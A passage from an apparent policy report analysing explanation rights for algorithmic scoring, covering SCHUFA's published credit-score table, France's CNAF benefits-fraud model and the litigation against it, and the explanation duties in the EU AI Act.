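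SCHUFA says it redesigned the score because people's behaviour has changed since its previous method, from 2016, with the growth of small loans and comparison websites, and because people want to control their own data. It describes the new transparency as voluntary. Huertas links the change to the two CJEU judgments, which he thinks made the old approach untenable. The dates partly support his view, but more for the 2023 judgment than for the one in CK's case. Companies could test the new score from April 2025, only two months after the judgment in CK's case, and SCHUFA had probably done most of the design work by then.

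The table below applies the twelve criteria to an imaginary woman who has always paid her bills and never had a credit card or loan. Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany, lists the range of points for each criterion, and most of the steps in between come from SCHUFA's descriptions.

| Criterion | Points available | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
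| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Eleven years | 63 |
| Age of newest flexible credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries about accounts and cards in the past year | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | One | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
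| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record with instalment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 826 |

The highest values in the table add up to 999 and the lowest to 100, exactly the ends of SCHUFA's scale, so no hidden thirteenth factor affects the total. The one exception is that SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unpaid default, and tells the company making the inquiry only that a default exists.

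This table gives people nearly everything that the Vienna expert wanted for CK: the data, the formula, the value for each factor and the intervals. The CJEU did not count a complex formula as an explanation because it thought people would find it too hard to understand, but this formula is a sum of twelve numbers, so sending it is a good way to explain the score. The woman can also check the total without seeing anyone else's data. An agency with a readable model can therefore give an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible.

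SCHUFA's publication of its table also weakens the case for secrecy. A competitor could copy the table in an afternoon but would still lack SCHUFA's records on 68 million people, which are probably worth far more than the weights.

### One score before and after a loan

The woman's 826 points put her in SCHUFA's best class, "outstanding", which starts at 776. "Good" runs from 709 to 775 and "acceptable" from 642 to 708. Because her score is the sum of the points for each criterion, she can work out how a change would affect it.

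| What she does | Criteria that change | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes out a mortgage | Mortgage, 0 to 55 | 881 | Outstanding |
| Gets her first credit card | Oldest card, 24 to 0; account and card inquiries, 117 to 82 | 767 | Good |
| Moves to a new flat | Current address, 63 to 0 | 763 | Good |
| Takes out a two-year instalment loan | Record with loans, 9 to 0; recent loans, 66 to a lower value | 751–817 | Good or outstanding |
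| Takes out a seven-year instalment loan | As for the two-year loan; remaining term, 61 to 0 | 690–756 | Acceptable or good |

The results for instalment loans are ranges because Expatica gives the points only for no recent loans (66) and for three or more (0). One new loan lowers her score by somewhere between 0 and 66 points. The other results are exact, as long as nothing else about her changes.

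Borrowing a few hundred thousand euros for a house raises her score by 55 points, while getting a credit card she may hardly use lowers it by 59. SCHUFA explains that people with mortgages default less often, partly because a bank examines their finances closely before it lends. SCHUFA cannot yet tell from a new card how she will handle it. According to SCHUFA, someone without a card gets 24 points, while someone with a new one gets none for the first six months, then 14, then 23 after a year. By then the inquiry for the card has dropped out of the twelve-month count, so her score is only one point below where it started.

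A loan can also eventually raise her score. While she is paying it off, she gets no points for her record with instalment loans, but SCHUFA awards 19 once she has repaid it, up from the nine she had before borrowing. When the loan no longer counts as recent, she would have 836 points, ten more than if she had never borrowed.

The score is a sum, so the points for one criterion don't depend on the others. But a single action can affect several criteria, as the credit card does, and one line of the table then doesn't show its full effect. The same applies to some of SCHUFA's advice, such as its recommendation to take one large loan rather than several small ones. With three small loans within a year, the woman would lose all 66 points for recent loans. With a single loan she would lose fewer of those points, but if it runs for more than six years, she would also lose 61 points for the remaining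 term, which she would keep with three short loans. She can see this tradeoff if she has the whole table.

### The score the lender uses

SCHUFA presents the new score as the first that consumers and companies both see. Before the change, it sold six scores to different industries, including banks, telecoms companies and mail-order firms. Since 2008 it had shown consumers a "base score" that, Huertas notes, did not match any of those six. People in Germany could therefore look up a score that no lender used to judge them, and something similar seems to have happened to CK.

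The gap has narrowed but will not close for some time. SCHUFA reported in spring 2026 that about 25% of the companies that had bought its industry scores were using the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of the year. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching, and SCHUFA is giving all customers until the end of 2028.

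In the meantime, the woman with 826 points may apply to a bank that still uses the old bank score, which weighs her behaviour differently. According to SCHUFA, inquiries made up 40% of the old score but make up only about 20% of the new one. If the bank refuses her, she won't be able to tell why from her twelve numbers. Under the judgment in CK's case, SCHUFA would have to explain to her the score that the bank received, if the bank had relied heavily on it.

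Even a bank that has switched may consider more than the score. The woman can calculate her total, but she also needs to know the bank's cut-off and what else it considered. SCHUFA's score leaves out income, for example, while Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess income and expenses. A lender therefore has to combine the score with other information, and only the lender can explain how it did so.

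### Whether readability costs accuracy

SCHUFA replaced an opaque credit score with a readable one for almost every adult in Germany. This looks like a large natural test of Rudin's claim that readable models can perform as well as complex ones on data such as loan files.

SCHUFA's new score shows that a readable score is workable. SCHUFA can sell banks a credit score that doesn't have hundreds of branches or thousands of weights, and some companies switched to the new score as soon as they could. SCHUFA says that the score still predicts well and that its customers' own tests confirm this. Huertas reports the claim without figures, and SCHUFA has an obvious interest in making it.

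SCHUFA has also published how people moved between classes. In Huertas's summary, 83% stay in the same class, 9% move up and 8% move down, most commonly from "outstanding" to "good". If these shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down. The figures suggest that the old and new scores largely agree, but they don't establish which is more accurate for the people whose class changed.

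To settle the question, SCHUFA would have to apply both scores to the same past borrowers and see who defaulted. A common measure is the percentage of pairs, each made up of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, in which the defaulter has the lower score. If that figure were 80% for the old score and 79% for the new one, making the score readable would have lowered it by one percentage point.

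How much that matters depends on how many more bad loans the readable score lets through. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loans and loses €2,500 on each default. If the readable score lets through 2,100 bad loans instead of 2,000, the bank loses an extra €250,000, or €2.50 per loan. Many borrowers would gladly pay that for a score they could check. If the number of bad loans rose to 4,000, the extra loss would be €50 per loan, and the bank would have a serious argument for the complex model. Rudin and her critics disagree partly about which of these cases is typical, and SCHUFA could answer that question for Germany by publishing its tests.

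Even then, the comparison would be limited evidence about complex models, because SCHUFA had built its earlier scores with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Górski considers this method inherently understandable, at least to someone with the right training. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, could already name several ingredients of the older scores, such as the number of current accounts, credit cards and phone contracts. When SCHUFA launched an online simulator, The Paypers reported that it let people try more than 1,800 combinations of answers. But SCHUFA kept the weights secret. The redesign therefore replaced a fairly simple secret score with an even simpler public one. This supports Rudin's view that much opacity in credit scoring is a choice, but it doesn't show whether twelve criteria can match a large modern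 machine-learning model.

Two other effects could make a published table less accurate over time. The first is that people may start to manage their scores. This does no harm when they do it by paying bills on time, which also makes them a better risk. But keeping an unused credit card for fifteen years raises the score by up to 57 points compared with having no card, without making the holder any more likely to repay. If enough people did this, the age of a card would predict repayment less accurately.

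The other effect is on lenders, whom Huertas advises to check whether twelve criteria are enough for their purposes or whether they need additional data or models of their own. A bank that feeds SCHUFA's readable score into an unreadable private model may gain accuracy but loses the explanation. Rudin's argument would have to apply to the bank's final model, and a readable input does little to satisfy it.

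### What people complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints that people brought to advice centres in the new score's first months, between March and May 2026. The federation chose especially striking cases and warns that they can't show how common the problems are.

Several people said their score had worsened although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts scored 695 points, which is only "acceptable". This can happen because none of the criteria measures wealth or income. Someone with plenty of money will still lose points for having recently moved, for not owning a house and for having opened a few accounts.

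Others complained that SCHUFA would not explain their scores, even though anyone can supposedly add them up. One man asked specific questions and got a general description of the procedure. Another wanted to correct the date he had moved into his home, which determines up to 94 points, but SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. A third asked for a review and was told that his score was correct and could not change.

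But many of the people in the report understood their scores quite well. One objected that he lost points for regularly switching to cheaper providers. SCHUFA gives 99 points for up to one inquiry from outside banking and 71 for two, counting inquiries within 28 days of each other as one. Someone who changes both phone company and insurer in a year could therefore lose 28 points if each company makes an inquiry. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. One person asked what a flat had to do with finances, and another asked why living on credit for longer should count as a good sign.

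All of these people had found the criterion that hurt them and wanted to know why it was fair to use it. They did not need a better account of the calculation. The published table made their objection possible by showing how many points a move or an old credit card was worth, which they would not have known under the old score. SCHUFA had little to say in reply.

### Explanation and justification

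Górski thinks that technical explanations of credit decisions usually tell people too little or too much. Some disclose only that an automated system was involved, while others give formulas and weights without connecting them to the person's situation. In both cases, the lender can formally comply with the law while the applicant learns nothing she can use, which he calls a regulatory fiction.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the reasoning that shows the conclusion is sound. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the experiments. Górski places most explainable AI in the context of discovery, because it traces how the model got from inputs to output. But he thinks a refused applicant needs a justification that refers to legal,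 procedural and social norms.

Time at the current address shows the difference between explaining a score and justifying it. The explanation is that the woman in the example got 0 of 94 points because she had just moved. SCHUFA adds that, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This begins to justify the criterion, but a full justification would include how much more often such people default and whether the pattern holds among people with the same payment record. It would also have to show that the criterion is lawful. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate, and a recent move may not meet that standard for a small loan.

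Justifications have their own weakness, because someone can write one afterwards for almost any decision. A bank could refuse a woman because her postcode lowered her score in its model, and then justify the refusal by her short credit history, which might be a good reason in itself but was not the one behind the decision. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" protects her against this, and it belongs to what Górski calls the context of discovery.

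Górski wants the legal right to an explanation to include a justification alongside the technical account. This is more moderate than his title, which suggests giving up explanation altogether. On this reading, the technical account shows that the stated reason was the real one, and the justification shows that it was also a good one.

Whether the law already requires both is less certain. The CJEU refers to procedure and principles, which a company can describe fully without justifying them. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive offers slightly more support, since explaining the "risks" and "significance" of automated processing goes beyond explaining its mechanics. The purpose of these rights also supports Górski's argument. The CJEU wants people to be able to contest decisions, and someone who knows only that a move lowered her score by 63 points can contest little besides the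 date of the move.

A new German provision may help settle this. The law implementing the directive adds section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, with effect from November 2026. The consumer federation describes it as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, with requirements on transparency and on the data that agencies may use, although people must still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR. The federation's open questions are mostly about justification: how to stop scores from unfairly disadvantaging people by using characteristics unrelated to payment, and how to ensure the quality of the models.

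## French rules on public algorithms and the scoring of benefit claimants

French law sets a stricter standard of explanation for public offices than EU law sets for scoring companies such as SCHUFA, but only where an algorithm decides alone. The standard comes from decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, in which the Constitutional Council reviewed a bill adapting French data protection law to the GDPR. The bill allowed public offices to make decisions about individuals, such as refusing a benefit, entirely by algorithm. The Council accepted this on condition that the office tells the person it used an algorithm. If she appeals, the office must review her case without relying on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

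The Council also required the office to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled her case. An office therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the office checking and approving the changes.

This rule still allows an office to train a model on past cases, as long as it freezes the model and approves each new version. Even a large neural network could meet that condition. The requirement for a detailed explanation would be harder to meet, because the office would have to rely on a post hoc explanation that might not match what the network did. The CJEU requires a scoring company's explanation to be concise, but a French office's explanation must be both detailed and easy to follow. This is easiest to achieve with a model short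 enough to read.

The code on relations between the public and the administration lists what the office must tell a person who asks:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and where they came from
- which parameters it applied to her, and with what weights
- which operations it performed

The Digital Republic Act of 2016 introduced these duties, which also cover decisions that an official took with an algorithm's help. More than four years later, the member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the government why one of the act's transparency measures had still not taken effect. She also asked whether the decisions concerned might be invalid, since they were so plainly automated.

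The code makes an exception for legally protected secrets. But under the Council's decision, an office may not let an algorithm decide alone if such a secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. An office that wants to keep its algorithm secret therefore has a reason to leave the last step of the decision to an official.

### How the family benefits agency builds its score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) heads the 101 local offices that pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million French households. Every month its algorithm scores each household's risk of having been overpaid. Local inspectors get a list of households ranked from highest to lowest score and use it to choose whom to check.

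CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the version that the offices began using in January 2026. The model predicts whether a household has an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months. CNAF built it from a random sample of 12,000 households that inspectors had checked, so the model did not simply learn whom inspectors already suspected. Of these households, 18% had such an overpayment. CNAF chose logistic regression, the method behind SCHUFA's earlier scores, so that people could understand the model. It freezes the model for several years at a time. A model like this could quite easily meet the Constitutional Council's standard.

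CNAF publishes an odds ratio for each answer to each variable. The odds of an overpayment are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't, and the model multiplies them by each ratio that applies to the household. A ratio above 1 raises the risk and a ratio below 1 lowers it. CNAF calls these ratios "risk multipliers", which is slightly misleading because they multiply the odds rather than the risk. A ratio of 2 raises a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9) to 18% (odds of 2 to 9), and a 50% risk to 67%.

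The score combines two models. The first has 17 variables and covers the months before CNAF began pre-filling claimants' income declarations with data from employers and other agencies. The second has 11 variables and covers the months since. The models are combined according to how many of the past 24 months each covers, and from March 2027 only the second will count.

The table applies the second model to an imaginary woman who lives with her 20-year-old daughter, works for less than the full minimum wage, and stopped receiving the minimum-income benefit (RSA) a year and a half ago.

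| Variable | Her situation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Work of claimant and partner | Single | 1 |
| Child over 19 at home | Yes | 2.1 |
| Guardian manages the file | No | 1 |
| Average monthly benefits | €400 | 1.8 |
| Average monthly in-work benefit | €200 | 2.0 |
| Income | 0.8 times the minimum wage | 1 |
| Self-employed work in the past two years | No | 1 |
| Repeated, unchecked downward corrections to pre-filled income | No | 1 |
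| Confirmation of keeping student housing over the summer | No | 1 |
| Declarations for childcare benefit | No | 1 |
| Changes in entitlement to RSA in the past two years | One | 1.5 |
| Product | | 11.34 |

Her odds are about 11 times those of a claimant whose ratios are all 1. CNAF's note omits the constant needed to convert this into a probability. If that claimant had a 5% risk, hers would be about 37%. Under the same assumption, a working couple on more than twice the minimum wage, with under €200 a month in benefits and no in-work benefit, would have a risk below 2%.

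She can also see what would raise her score. If she lowers the pre-filled income figure by an average of €150 a month or more in at least two quarterly declarations, and the specialist unit does not examine the corrections, her odds nearly triple. In the example, her risk would rise to about 63%. Her score rises even if her corrections were right. CNAF found a large overpayment in 48% of the files in its sample that fitted this pattern.

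CNAF gives a reason for almost every ratio, which comes closer to justifying the score than SCHUFA's published table did. For a child over 19, for example, the reason is that a child who earns more than 55% of the minimum wage no longer counts as a dependant, and parents may forget to report the earnings.

Even a readable table can mislead. In the first model, a claimant's odds rise by a factor of 1.9 whether she declares that she receives maintenance payments from a former partner or that she receives none. Only people to whom the question doesn't apply get a ratio of 1. The variable therefore probably identifies everyone who has to file quarterly declarations, more than half of the sample, and has little to do with maintenance. Seen on its own, the ratio for claimants who receive payments looks like a penalty for separated parents.

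### From refusal to publication

CNAF had earlier refused to publish the code of the model then in use, which dated from 2018, and released parts of older versions instead. It cited an exception for documents whose release could hamper the search for offences. According to *Mémoire en réplique* (2025), by the claimants' lawyer Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the commission on access to administrative documents accepted this reason in December 2022 because the algorithm could uncover fraud.

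La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, and 14 other organisations then asked CNAF to stop scoring claimants. CNAF did not reply, and under French law its silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. In October La Quadrature du Net and its allies challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (case no. 498440). They argue that the score is a prohibited automated decision, intrudes on privacy more than its purpose justifies, and is discriminatory.

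On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of the new model. Five days later it filed a defence in which, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), it still argued for keeping the disputed version secret. It is hard to see why the 2018 model needed more protection than its successor, which is used to find the same overpayments among the same people. CNAF also says that its checks, apart from those of a specialist fraud unit, are meant to find mistakes, not fraud. That fits poorly with a secrecy claim based on the search for offences, although the commission had considered the possible effects of disclosure, not CNAF's purpose in building the model.

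La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 version on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when its lawyer filed his brief two days later. CNAF has since published that model's variables and odds ratios, though not its code, in *Modèle DMDE 2018*. The published ratios cover what the claimants had wanted to test. The model multiplied the odds by 1.6 if the person responsible for the file was a non-EU national rather than a French national, and by 1.7 if they were a lone parent rather than part of a couple with children. A lone mother from outside the EU therefore had 2.7 times the odds of a French mother in a couple whose file was otherwise identical.

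The 2018 model also used the number of times the office's letters to a claimant had come back undelivered, the number of documents the claimant had sent in, and the share of claimants in the area with low incomes. A recent legal dispute more than tripled the odds. CNAF dropped all of these from the new model, along with nationality, sex and address.

### A twofold risk and a fivefold rate of checks

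In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department gave the agency's ethics committee a study of whom the scores select. The claimants obtained it, and Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's December brief quotes these figures for the 2018 model:

| Households | Share of all claimants | Share of the highest 5% of scores | Share of checks the score prompted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
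| Receiving RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receiving benefit for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

Lone parents were 16% of claimants but faced 49% of these checks, which made them about five times as likely as other claimants to face one.

Part of the gap reflects a real difference in overpayments. In the random checks from which CNAF built the 2018 model, 18.7% of lone-parent households had a large, lasting overpayment, against roughly 9% of other households. The two sets of figures are several years apart, but they suggest that a group with about twice the risk received about five times the checks. Inspectors take files from the top of a ranked list, so a moderate difference in average risk can become a large difference in who reaches the top few per cent. CNAF acknowledges that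 the more checks inspectors make from the list, the further down they go and the less the checks concentrate on the riskiest groups.

An outsider who has only the source code can compare two imaginary claimants, as in the example above. She can't measure the disparity without also knowing how many real claimants resemble each one and how far down the list inspectors get. The most useful disclosure in this case was therefore an internal table of percentages that CNAF had not published.

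La Quadrature du Net (2026) writes that CNAF's study "recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects". The figures quoted in the briefs show that the score selects some groups far more often than others. This is not an admission of unlawful discrimination, because French law allows such a disparity if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. He replies, more convincingly, that the study covered every claimant in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result.

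The Defender of Rights, an independent public authority that deals with discrimination, intervened in October 2025. The December brief quotes her view that CNAF had not given enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. She considered that the claimants had raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which CNAF had to rebut. She also thought the court could not expect them to prove the exact effects of a model they could not see.

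The October study also covered the new model, which no longer uses the most sensitive variables. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reports that lone parents, households with a foreign member and people on several benefits are still over-represented among its highest scores. He does not say in his briefs whether the gaps have narrowed. The published ratios suggest why they could persist. The new model has no variable for lone parents, but a lone mother on one low wage is more likely than a couple on two good wages to receive the in-work benefit, and receiving it can by itself more than double her odds.

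### The agency's defence

CNAF argues that it must pay everyone the right amount but has too few inspectors to check everyone. Much of what it pays depends on what claimants declare under complicated rules, so errors are common. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) stresses that the algorithm prompts less than 1% of the agency's checks and that a human always decides whether to make one.

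The 1% figure is correct but understates the algorithm's role. Of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, 92% were automatic corrections based on data that other agencies sent. The algorithm prompted 46% of the on-site checks, which are the most intrusive kind. According to the December brief, inspectors may visit a claimant's home, look through her papers, question her neighbours and count the toothbrushes in her bathroom.

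CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain a link between it and overpayments, so it kept the ages of children and dropped the claimant's sex. It made an exception for nationality, which it removed at once even though foreign nationals face special conditions that can lead to overpayments. It still uses economic circumstances because most benefits depend on income and it sees no way to predict errors without them.

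The claimants accept that an office must know about income and children to calculate a benefit. They object to using the same facts to choose whom to investigate, because this puts people at a disadvantage. They also reject the argument that complicated rules justify the disparity, since the state made the rules complicated for the poorest claimants. CNAF's own reform gives this objection some support. The agency expects pre-filled declarations to cut errors considerably in the two benefits concerned, and preventing errors this way requires no investigations.

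Whether there is a fairer way to choose is partly an empirical question. CNAF says that random checks, or checks on the households with the largest payments, would fall more heavily on people with no income, who have less to get wrong in their declarations. That may be true, but random checks would also cut lone parents' share from 49% to about 16%, though they would presumably find fewer overpayments. A random check should find a large, lasting overpayment about 18% of the time, so the case for the model depends on how far it beats that figure. CNAF plans to compare the new model's results with both alternatives and to share its monitoring with the ethics committee. It reports €508.8 million in fraud for 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before, but that total comes from all its checks and doesn't measure the score's contribution.

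The model is also designed to detect only overpayments, although underpayments made up a quarter of the money that checks corrected in 2024. CNAF defends this choice by estimating that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This is a reasonable use of scarce inspectors, but it means that a claimant with a high score stands to lose more from a check than to gain.

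CNAF (2025) published a note of a November discussion by its ethics advisers. According to the note, the Council of Europe has urged public bodies since 2017 to give up such targeting models. The alternatives are to select cases at random or to provide a very rigorous justification, and the note predicts that CNAF will find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

### A score that only selects people for checks

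The Constitutional Council's strict standard applies when an algorithm is the sole basis of an individual administrative decision. CNAF's score does not seem to be such a decision, because no official signs it, CNAF does not notify claimants of it, and an inspector still has to decide whether to open a check. CNAF argues that this also puts the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

The agency's best evidence is that inspectors had not checked 37% of households with scores between 0.9 and 1 within 12 months. Inspectors also consider other information and plan their visits to save travel. But in the same data, the share of households checked rose with the score, from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for the highest scores. The national figures may also understate the score's influence, because each local office has its own threshold. According to the ethics committee's note, quoted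 in Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's January brief, inspectors check the top 1% almost exhaustively.

The score can also affect the check itself. A study that CNAF commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois, quoted in the December brief, found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a file had been selected. One staff member described colleagues who felt that if they had been sent, there must be something to find. An inspector who thinks this way is a weak safeguard against a misleading score, even though he formally makes the decision.

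The claimants rely on the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, under which a score can itself be a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. French law permits fully automated decisions only if they are administrative decisions, and the claimants agree with CNAF that the score is not an administrative decision. They argue that it therefore falls under the European ban without qualifying for the French exception.

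La Quadrature du Net reported in January 2026 that ten more organisations had joined the case and that the written phase would close at the end of the month. It expected a hearing in the spring. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled yet. The claimants also want the court to refer the case to the CJEU, which would further delay a ruling.

Neither side's position would give the woman in the example a detailed explanation of her score. The strict French standard would not apply to the score if CNAF wins on this point, and CNAF would have to stop producing the score if the claimants win. She would be entitled to the explanation the Constitutional Council described only if the court found that the score was both an automated decision under the GDPR and an administrative decision under French law. Until then, she can work out her relative odds from the published table, but not her local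 office's threshold, and she may not learn that her score was high until an inspector contacts her.

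## What the EU AI Act gives supervisors and what it gives affected people

In France, the best figures on whom the benefits score selected came from an internal study that the claimants had to obtain themselves. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives authorities a right to such material, but it gives the people affected much less. The Act treats AI systems mainly as products, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and border control.

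Suppose a logistics company buys software that scores applicants for a depot manager's job from 0 to 100. Its recruiters read only the applications that score at least 60. One applicant has managed a depot before, but she took a two-year career break and lacks a safety certificate. She scores 41 and receives a standard rejection. Under the Act, the software firm is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer.

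### What the provider and the employer know

The provider has the model, its code and its training data. It must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and the results of tests for accuracy and potential discrimination.

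Smaller providers may use a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Many sellers of hiring software are probably small enough to qualify.

The logistics company does not receive the technical file. Article 13, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions also cover its performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and its ability to help explain its outputs "where applicable".

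Article 13 sets an explainability threshold. Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, the system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, notice malfunctions, override it, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. This assumes that people who understand an output will supervise the system better, which isn't always true.

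The threshold is vague about what interpreting an output involves. A recruiter might interpret the score of 41 by knowing that most applicants with similar scores had done badly in similar jobs. Or she might need to know that the career break lowered this applicant's score by 25 points. The Act doesn't specify which reading is correct, require a particular method or ban models that are hard to interpret. A provider could argue that a reliable score with clear guidance on its use is transparent enough, and an authority would have to decide whether to accept that.

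### What the authorities can demand

Each member state appoints a market surveillance authority to enforce the Act. This authority can demand the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system, if necessary through remote access. It can also see the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that other tests and checks are not enough.

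Bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can also obtain information. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to ask the market surveillance authority for it, and the authority requests it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the system breaks the law, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests.

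An authority that finds a violation can order the company to correct the system or withdraw it from the market, usually within 15 working days. It can also demand changes to a compliant system that still threatens people's rights, but none of these measures would reopen the woman's application.

The authority may request only the data it strictly needs, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once it no longer needs them. If the software firm also developed the general-purpose AI model its product runs on, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the firm instead, while the logistics company remains under the national authority. Complaints about the model and about the employer's explanation would then go to different supervisors.

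No authority has to read the file before the system goes on sale. Under a procedure called internal control, the provider checks its own documentation and declares that the system complies. The authority could therefore never look for the evidence of discrimination in this hiring system, even if it has the right to see it. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, regards the Act's heavy reliance on such self-assessment as a limit on what disclosure to supervisors can achieve.

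The applicant can complain to the authority, which must take her complaint into account under its own procedures. The Act doesn't entitle her to an investigation or a copy of the findings. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) doubt whether this right to complain deserves to be called a remedy.

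In some countries, an affected person may not yet know where to complain. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, but a year later only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of a contact point, according to FPF. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent provisional notifications.

### What the applicant can demand

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to obtain from the employer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The European Parliament added this right late in the negotiations. The Commission's draft contained no similar right, and negotiators disagreed about whether a product safety law should include strong individual rights.

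The right to an explanation applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner say that not inviting someone to a job interview can qualify.

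The employer might tell the woman that the software gave her 41 points, that recruiters did not read applications below 60, and that the main elements of the decision were the missing certificate and the time since her last job. If this explanation is true, it probably satisfies Article 86. She learns that no human read her application, and she could object if the employer was wrong about the certificate or the time since her last job. But she doesn't learn how other applicants fared or whether the model can predict who will manage a depot well.

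| What someone might ask | The employer | The authority | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software influence the rejection? | Knows | Can find out by investigating her case | Must be told if she asks |
| Which facts counted most against her? | Knows if the software shows them | Can test her application | Gets the employer's account |
| What does the model optimise for? | May learn some of this from the instructions | Can read it in the technical file | No right to know |
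| Do women with similar records score lower? | Knows if the instructions cover it | Can read the test results or order new tests | No right to know |
| What was in the training data? | May get a description | Can examine the data | No right to know |

The Act's preamble supports a more generous reading, because it states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A woman who suspects discrimination could argue that she needs to know how the software treated career breaks, even if the employer would prefer to mention only the certificate. Article 86 also has no exception for systems that are hard to explain, so an employer who can't identify the main elements of a decision isn't excused because the model is opaque.

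But the Article 86 right to an explanation has several gaps. A provider can classify its system as outside the high-risk category if the system does not materially influence decisions, and Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 then does not apply. They add that an employer who uses a high-risk system cannot avoid Article 86 by claiming to have given the system's score little weight. The authority can overrule the provider's classification, but the applicant cannot.

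She also has to know that the employer used AI. The Act requires deployers to tell people this, but an employer who breaks that duty may also avoid requests for explanations. As a partial solution, Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that if there are objective signs of AI use, such as its being common in the sector, the employer should have to give some account of how it reached the decision. They would not set this burden too high, because it is difficult for an employer to prove that it did not use AI.

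Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. In this example the score alone determined whether a recruiter read the application, so the applicant could probably rely on the GDPR, as CK did in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Article 86 would matter more to her if the recruiters had read every application with the scores beside them. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 covers any use of a system's output that could materially influence the result, even if a human makes a genuine decision.

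If the employer refuses to explain, she might claim damages. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that she would need to show a loss, mainly that she had a worse chance of challenging the rejection. That is hard to prove without knowing what the explanation would have revealed.

### Whether the right applies before December 2027

The applicant may have to wait for these protections. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed most duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. FPF attributes the delay partly to technical standards and official guidance being slow to develop.

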